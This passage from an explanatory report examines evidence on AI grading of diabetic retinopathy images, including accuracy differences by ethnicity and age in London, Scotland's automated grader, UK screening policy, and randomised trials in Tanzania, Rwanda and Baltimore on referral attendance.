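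They then added synthetic photographs of the missing kind, and the gap nearly closed. *A survey of recent methods for addressing AI fairness and bias* describes a common way to make such images, which is to train two networks against each other. One network generates images and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones, until the generated images become convincing.

The experiment shows that gaps in the training photographs can make a system less accurate for some groups than for others. It doesn't show how large the problem is in products on sale, because few developers would leave out every diseased eye from one group. Synthetic photographs also can't supply signs of disease that the real ones lacked.

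### Ethnicity, age and deprivation in London

North East London is a good place to test real products for such differences. White patients made 32% of the visits in the study, South Asian patients 39% and Black patients 17%, and many patients lived in deprived areas. Rudnicka and colleagues chose the study's size to measure sensitivity for proliferative disease about equally precisely in all three groups.

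Each product's sensitivity for pre-proliferative and proliferative disease usually varied by less than two percentage points between groups, but by up to seven points with age. It did not differ systematically by ethnicity, sex or the deprivation of the area where patients lived. This is reassuring because patients with these stages of disease are the most likely to lose their sight.

Milder disease and false alarms varied much more. In the table the first figure in each cell is the share of referable visits flagged and the second is the share of non-referable visits flagged, leaving out visits that people found ungradable:

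| Patients | DRISTi | EyeArt | MONA | NEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 91.0% / 54.4% | 97.8% / 35.8% | 82.5% / 10.0% | 99.1% / 70.5% |
| Black | 83.9% / 37.8% | 98.5% / 48.1% | 84.0% / 16.3% | 98.2% / 69.3% |
| South Asian | 86.4% / 38.5% | 98.3% / 39.7% | 84.6% / 15.1% | 98.6% / 68.9% |
| Aged 30–44 | 85.9% / 25.4% | 98.6% / 32.4% | 88.5% / 11.4% | 99.0% / 66.3% |
| Aged 75 and over | 88.9% / 66.4% | 97.5% / 56.2% | 76.2% / 16.9% | 97.9% / 77.5% |

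DRISTi flagged white patients' visits more often than Black patients', both with and without referable disease. It missed referable disease in 16 of every 100 Black patients who had it, compared with nine of every 100 white patients. This pattern would be expected if the software generally gave white patients' photographs higher scores, so that the same threshold flagged them more readily. EyeArt raised false alarms more often for Black patients, but its sensitivity was nearly the same for both groups.

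For visits with no sign of retinopathy, the gap in false positive rates between patient groups ranged from half a percentage point to 44 points, depending on the product and the groups compared. The 44-point gap is probably between age groups for DRISTi, since its false positive rate in the table rises by 41 points between patients in their thirties and early forties and those over 75. Cataracts and small pupils reduce the quality of older people's photographs, and a photograph the software can't assess counts as a false positive if the patient is healthy.

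In triage, a human grader can overturn these false alarms. If a clinic used the same software to refer patients directly, DRISTi's false-positive rate would mean unnecessary appointments for two-thirds of people over 75 without referable disease.

MONA's results in older people are more worrying. Its average sensitivity was 84.2%, but it missed 24% of referable disease in patients aged 75 and over, compared with 12% in those aged 30 to 44. In the older group, it cleared 41% of visits that were either referable or ungradable.

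Human graders' accuracy also varied between patient groups, though less than the software's. The graders who read the photographs first classed 94.1% of white patients' visits with proliferative disease as referable, compared with 97.6% of Black patients'. They were also less accurate with older patients. Requiring software to perform equally well for every group would therefore hold it to a stricter standard than human graders meet, but software repeats its errors at every clinic that uses it, whereas graders differ from one another.

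Results from one programme can't show how a product would perform across the whole country. North East London serves an unusually diverse and deprived population, and a product that works equally well for all groups of patients there might still do worse with another region's cameras or patients.

### Scotland's automated grader

Scotland's screening programme has used an automated grader, iGradingM, since 2011. Macdonald and colleagues describe it as a rules-based system, meaning that people wrote its rules for classifying images, though the UK National Screening Committee's review calls it machine learning. The software clears visits without retinopathy and passes the rest, including ungradable ones, to up to three levels of human graders.

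Fleming and colleagues (2024) tested iGradingM on 744 photographs from the Scottish programme's quality checks. The human graders caught 95.8% of retinopathy of any grade, and iGradingM caught significantly less, both alone and combined with the human graders who normally follow it. The combined result matters more, because those graders can correct the software's false alarms but never see the visits it clears.

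The photographs were much harder to grade than those in routine screening, because the organisers had chosen difficult and referable cases and 91% showed retinopathy. The test therefore can't show how many patients Scottish screening misses, but it does suggest that long use is poor evidence that an automated grader is as good as human graders. A newer system might do better in the same role, and the Scottish team has developed one based on deep learning, but it isn't on the market.

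### When graders know the machine's answer

The London study tested each product alone, but in triage people would grade images after the software, and its results may change their grading. Macdonald and colleagues warn about anchoring, the tendency to rely on information one has already received. A grader who would have called an eye healthy may decide that a speck must be a microaneurysm because the software flagged the eye.

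If anchoring made graders accept 2% of the software's false alarms as referable disease (a rate invented for illustration), many patients would be referred unnecessarily. NEC flagged about 119,000 non-referable visits in the London sample, so about 2,400 would be wrongly marked for referral over two years. MONA had about 23,000 false alarms, so the figure would be about 460. Later graders could reverse some of these mistakes, unless they also knew the software's result. Anchoring therefore weakens the usual case for tolerating low specificity in triage.

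Attention could also shift the other way, because a grader who had dismissed dozens of false alarms in a row might dismiss a real case as well. Apart from visits with ungradable photographs, about five in six of the visits NEC flagged were not referable. No study in the committee's 2026 review used software as the first grader in a pathway like England's and then compared the final grades with those of an all-human pathway, so the size of either effect is unknown.

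England already hides the first grader's answer from the second, and it could hide the software's answer too. But if the software decides which visits reach the grader, a visit's presence in the queue suggests that the software flagged it. With MONA, a quarter of the queue would be healthy-looking visits from the random check, so a grader couldn't be sure that the software had flagged any particular visit. With NEC, only about one visit in 30 would come from the random check. A larger random sample would hide the software's answers better and catch more of its misses, but it would save less work.

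### The UK's position

The committee received a first proposal to use such software in England in 2019. Its 2021 review found an earlier version of EyeArt safe and cost-effective but found too little evidence for widespread use. In April 2025, Macdonald and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the London study, called for proof in stages.

The first stage of evaluation is a large test on stored photographs, like the one in London. Next, the software can run alongside human graders in a working clinic without anyone acting on its answers, which exposes problems with equipment and data that would not appear on a research server. The last stage compares screening programmes with and without the software while its answers affect patients. A randomised trial would do this best. Organisers could make the trial cheaper by assigning whole screening centres instead of individual patients, or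 by switching centres to the software one after another in random order.

The committee wants these studies to judge the whole pathway, including the human grading that follows the software, and to measure benefits to patients. A trial would have to be very large and long to detect a difference in blindness, which takes years to develop. Macdonald and colleagues accept that researchers may instead estimate sight loss from the grades, because there is plenty of evidence about how the disease progresses from each grade.

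In 2025, a separate group of experts and other interested parties agreed that software must detect sight-threatening disease at least as well as the current programme, perform adequately across ages, sexes, ethnicities and types of diabetes, and be cost-effective.

By March 2026 the committee's external reviewers considered the accuracy requirement met for some products. In the London study they accepted only NEC, EyeArt and EyeCheckup as having sensitivity comparable to human graders for referable disease, with no evidence of bias by age or ethnicity. They were stricter than Rudnicka and colleagues, who emphasised the more serious grades, which all eight products detected well. The choice between these readings depends on how much weight to give mild maculopathy, which accounts for most of the disagreement between products. Mild maculopathy usually leads to closer monitoring instead of immediate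 treatment, but it is the disease that screening finds most often.

The reviewers found no UK study since 2020 of whether the software is good value. They found four before-and-after studies of its effect on patients and services, from Spain and the United States, but none measured sight loss. They recommended trying the more accurate products in working NHS clinics, at first sending more than the usual 10% of cleared visits to a human grader. They also wanted continued monitoring, since companies regularly update their software and a new version may behave differently.

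A longer interval between screenings makes that caution more important. In 2016 the UK National Screening Committee recommended screening people at low risk every two years, and England adopted this in October 2023. If software now clears a patient by mistake, the next chance to find the disease may be two years away. The FDA accepted IDx-DR's misses partly because patients would be tested again within a year.

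The UK National Screening Committee then asked the public for comments. Its announcement, *UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence* (2026), repeats that the committee does not currently recommend automated grading and that some products could be tested in the NHS. The consultation closed on 3 August 2026, and the committee does not appear to have published a new recommendation by early December.

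## Randomised trials: whether patients reach a specialist

A correct grade helps a patient only if the patient hears the result, believes it, gets to a clinic and finds a specialist with time for an examination. Sensitivity and specificity measure only the grading. If software catches 95 of 100 people with referable disease and 36% of them see a specialist, 34 people get care. Less sensitive software that catches only 80 does more good if half of them see a specialist, because 40 people get care.

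In a randomised trial of a screening pathway, researchers assign people by chance to the new pathway or the usual one. Any other differences between the groups that affect attendance, such as how far people live from the hospital, are then due to luck. The researchers compare what happens to the two groups. Teams in Tanzania, Rwanda and the United States have run such trials with retinopathy software.

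### The three trials

The Tanzanian trial, published in The Lancet Global Health in October 2026, recruited 2,378 people with diabetes at 24 hospitals. *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* (Cleland, Bascaran and colleagues, 2024) describes the design. Everyone had eye drops and two photographs of each eye. In one group, a program called SELENA+ graded the photographs on the spot and a member of the screening team explained the result face to face. In the other group, a trainee ophthalmologist graded them at the referral hospital, and patients got their results by phone or text message, typically after two to four weeks. The team chose SELENA+ partly because it works offline, which avoids the slow uploads that delayed clinics in Thailand.

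The main outcome was the share of people with referable disease who attended the hospital's eye clinic within eight weeks of screening. According to the International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs*, this share was 35.9% after AI-supported screening and 18.2% after standard screening. Those who attended took 10.9 days on average in the AI group and 36.9 days in the standard group.

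The planners expected 22.5% of participants to have referable disease. If they were right, each group had about 268 such people, and roughly 96 in the AI group and 49 in the standard group saw a specialist. A rough 95% interval for the difference would then be 10 to 25 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The AI pathway would have brought one more person with referable disease to a specialist for every 25 people screened.

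In the Rwandan trial, RAIDERS (2022), Orbis, an eye care charity, used its own software, Cybersight AI, at four diabetes clinics in and near Kigali. The software flagged 275 of 823 patients, and only those flagged took part. Half heard the result immediately. The others got their referral advice by text message and phone three to five days later, after a person had graded the photographs. Within 30 days of hearing, 51.5% of the first group and 39.6% of the second had gone to their referral appointment (p = 0.048). If one more patient in the second group had gone, the p-value would have been above 0.05.

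The US trial, ACCESS, randomised 164 people aged 8 to 21 at two sites of a children's diabetes centre in Baltimore (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024, *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*). In one group, IDx-DR examined their eyes during the diabetes appointment. The others got a scripted explanation of why eye examinations matter, a guide to arranging one, and a referral to an optometrist or ophthalmologist. Within six months, 100% of the AI group and 22% of the other group had completed an eye examination. The 100% was almost guaranteed, because the AI group had their examination at the visit where they joined the trial. The trial still shows that the software could read photographs taken without drops for everyone in the AI group, and that most of the young people referred elsewhere did not have an examination within six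 months.

Wolf and colleagues also measured how many people saw an eye clinician, which is closer to what the other two teams measured. The three trials counted different people, though:

| Trial | People counted | Attended, AI group | Attended, comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanzania | Everyone with referable disease | 35.9% | 18.2% |
| Rwanda | Everyone the software flagged | 51.5% (70 of 136) | 39.6% (55 of 139) |
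| United States | AI group: those the software flagged; comparison group: everyone | 64% (16 of 25) | 22% (18 of 82) |

The American comparison is the weakest. The 25 people in the AI group had just learned that they had eye disease, while the 82 in the other group knew only that they were due for a check, so the two groups were likely to attend at different rates.

### How the trials counted misses and false alarms

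In the Tanzanian trial, graders from England's screening programme decided who had referable disease, regardless of what the software or the trainee had concluded. They counted pre-proliferative and proliferative disease, signs of disease close to the centre of the macula, and ungradable photographs as referable. A patient whom the software wrongly cleared therefore stayed in the count and was usually recorded as a non-attender, because nobody had told them to see a specialist, so missed cases appropriately lowered the attendance rate.

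False alarms didn't affect this outcome, so a pathway that sent every patient to the hospital might have scored even better while filling the clinic with people who didn't need to be there. Cleland and colleagues planned to count patients who attended because of a false alarm as a separate outcome. At the 89% specificity SELENA+ had in Zambia, there would be about 100 false alarms in the AI group. Another product might do worse. Four commercial systems differed meaningfully in accuracy on Tanzanian patients, according to the International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*. At an illustrative specificity of 75%, software would wrongly flag about 230 people in a group of this size, nearly as many as the 268 expected to have referable disease.

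In the trial, trainees also graded the AI group's photographs. If they found disease that the software had missed and a senior grader agreed, the team contacted the patient. A programme that adopts the software to save the trainees' time won't have this safeguard.

The Rwandan trial, by contrast, did not include the 548 people whom the software cleared, so missed disease couldn't affect the result. It did include people flagged by mistake, and a healthy person who made a needless journey to a specialist counted as a success. Nearly a quarter of the 275 participants had no sign of retinopathy and were flagged only for another abnormality.

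In Baltimore, a retina specialist reviewed all the software's photographs, partly because IDx-DR is not authorised for people under 22. Judged against the specialist's grades, the software had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 78.9%. Of the 25 positive results among 81 people, ten were therefore correct and 15 were false alarms. At least six of the 16 people who went to an eye clinician must have gone because of a false alarm.

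None of the 18 people in the comparison group who had an eye examination turned out to have disease. If the groups were alike, about ten people in the comparison group had it, and none of them reached an eye clinician within six months. This is arguably stronger evidence for the software than the 64% figure, but it rests on very few people, and the two groups were diagnosed by different methods. One of the study's authors, Michael Abràmoff, founded the company that makes IDx-DR.

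### Speed, conversation or accuracy

The AI pathway in Tanzania differed from the standard one in how the photographs were graded, how soon patients got their results, and whether they got them in person. The trial wasn't designed to separate the effects of these differences.

Better grading probably explains only a small part of the gain. If SELENA+ caught 92% of referable disease, as it did in Zambia, then about 39% of the people it correctly flagged attended. If patients in the standard group had been equally willing to go, the trainees would have had to miss more than half of all referable disease to bring attendance down to 18.2%. The general ophthalmologists in Krause and colleagues' study missed about a quarter. If the trainees did the same, raising their sensitivity to 92% would alone have increased attendance by about four points of the 17.7-point gain.

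The remaining differences between the groups are how quickly patients got their results and how they were counselled. Both groups heard the same counselling script, but the standard group heard it by phone rather than face to face. Cleland and colleagues note that older and poorer people in the region often have little access to a phone, and that the region has no widely available postal service, so some patients in the standard group may never have received their result.

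The wait also shortened the time that patients in the standard group had to attend. A patient who waited four weeks for a phone call had only four weeks left before the trial counted them as a non-attender. Cleland and colleagues chose an eight-week limit because a shorter one would have favoured the AI group even more. The wait accounts for much of the 26-day difference in how soon the two groups attended, since the standard group spent two to four weeks waiting for the call.

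RAIDERS comes closest to testing speed alone, because the same software chose the patients in both groups. The gain was 12 points, smaller than in Tanzania, but the faster result also removed a much shorter delay. Speed was not the only difference between the groups, however. Fierce Biotech reports that staff could use pictures of patients' own retinas to teach them about the disease while they were still in the clinic. Some patients in the fast group could also see an ophthalmologist the same day, which saved them a second journey.

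*Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) pooled six studies, including the Rwandan and American trials but not the Tanzanian one. Patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend after AI-assisted screening (95% interval 1.18 to 3.03). Leigh and colleagues rate the certainty as low, because the results varied widely and studies that found no benefit may have gone unpublished. Four of the six studies were not randomised. Several teams also added reminders, scheduling calls or education when they introduced the software.

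The gains were largest, at 37 and 42 points, where clinics had previously sent everyone with diabetes to an eye clinician without taking photographs first. The gains were 12 to 24 points where people already graded photographs, and Tanzania's gain of nearly 18 points fits this group. The software presumably helps most where it replaces a vague instruction to get an eye examination with a specific finding.

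### Whether a person could do it as fast

Patients can get immediate results without automated grading. *Redesigning Clinical Pathways for Immediate Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Results* describes a test in which optometrists read each photograph while the patient was still in the office. Staff then explained the result and, when needed, booked the specialist appointment. Among patients advised to see a specialist within a month, attendance rose from 35% to 72%.

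The 35% came from earlier patients, so other changes in the clinics may have contributed to the gain, and the booking may have mattered as much as the speed. Still, the gain was larger than in either African trial, without any AI. This is good evidence that much of the benefit comes from telling patients straight away and making the next step easy.

Finding people to read the photographs is difficult. A rich country may be able to afford an optometrist in every clinic, but Cleland and colleagues describe Tanzanian services in which the same few staff screen patients, follow them up and treat them. A remote grader on call could serve several clinics. In Thailand, nurses who sent worrying photographs by instant message sometimes got an answer within hours, if a doctor was free to look. Software is probably the cheaper way to get an answer in minutes at 24 hospitals. Where there are plenty of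 graders, a health service could try to speed up their work before buying software.

Leigh and colleagues call for factorial trials, which vary each ingredient separately. A simple version would have four groups: software with an immediate result, software with a delayed result, a human grader with an immediate result, and a human grader with a delayed result. Comparing the two immediate groups would show what the software adds beyond speed. The Tanzanian trial compared only immediate software results with delayed human ones, so its design can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of speed.

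### The patients who stayed away

In Tanzania's AI group, about 64% of people with referable disease did not reach the eye clinic within eight weeks. The software had missed some of them, but most of the others had been told in person that they needed to go. On the assumption above, software that missed nobody would have raised attendance only to about 39%.

The counselling was designed to remove two obstacles: not knowing that the disease can be treated, and not knowing where the hospital was. In 300 earlier interviews, patients who knew these things were more likely to attend. The remaining obstacles are presumably practical, such as the fare, a lost day's earnings and the distance, since a single hospital served patients from two regions. Grading software can't do much about those, but a mobile laser clinic or a paid bus fare might help.

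Attendance in the comparison groups was also far lower than the researchers expected. In Baltimore, Wolf and colleagues assumed that about 60% of the comparison group would have an eye examination, but 22% did. In Tanzania, Cleland and colleagues expected 42% and found 18.2%. The 42% came from an earlier programme and covered only people who had been referred, whereas the trial's figure includes people whose disease the grader missed. But the gap is large, and a health service that plans its eye clinics on the assumption that patients will come may also be overestimating attendance.

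### Why the trials did not measure blindness

Attendance is a step towards treatment, but Cleland and colleagues state that their trial was too small to show an effect on how many people were treated. An effect on sight would be much harder to detect.

Suppose that 10% of people with untreated referable disease go blind within five years, that treatment prevents 95% of this blindness, and that everyone who attends is treated and nobody else is. The 95% comes from the Tanzanian protocol, which gives it for people with sight-threatening disease. The other assumptions have no source. With 268 people with referable disease in each group, about 18 would go blind in the AI group and 22 in the standard group. Chance could easily produce a difference of four.

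A trial would need about 3,800 people with referable disease in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. It would have to screen about 34,000 people, 14 times as many as in Tanzania, and follow those with referable disease for five years. Even these numbers are optimistic, because some people who attend won't be treated, and some who don't attend at first will do so later.

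Cleland and colleagues planned instead to estimate the long-term effect with a Markov model, which simulates patients moving between stages of disease year by year, using probabilities from other research. The estimate will depend heavily on how many of the patients who reached the hospital were treated in time.
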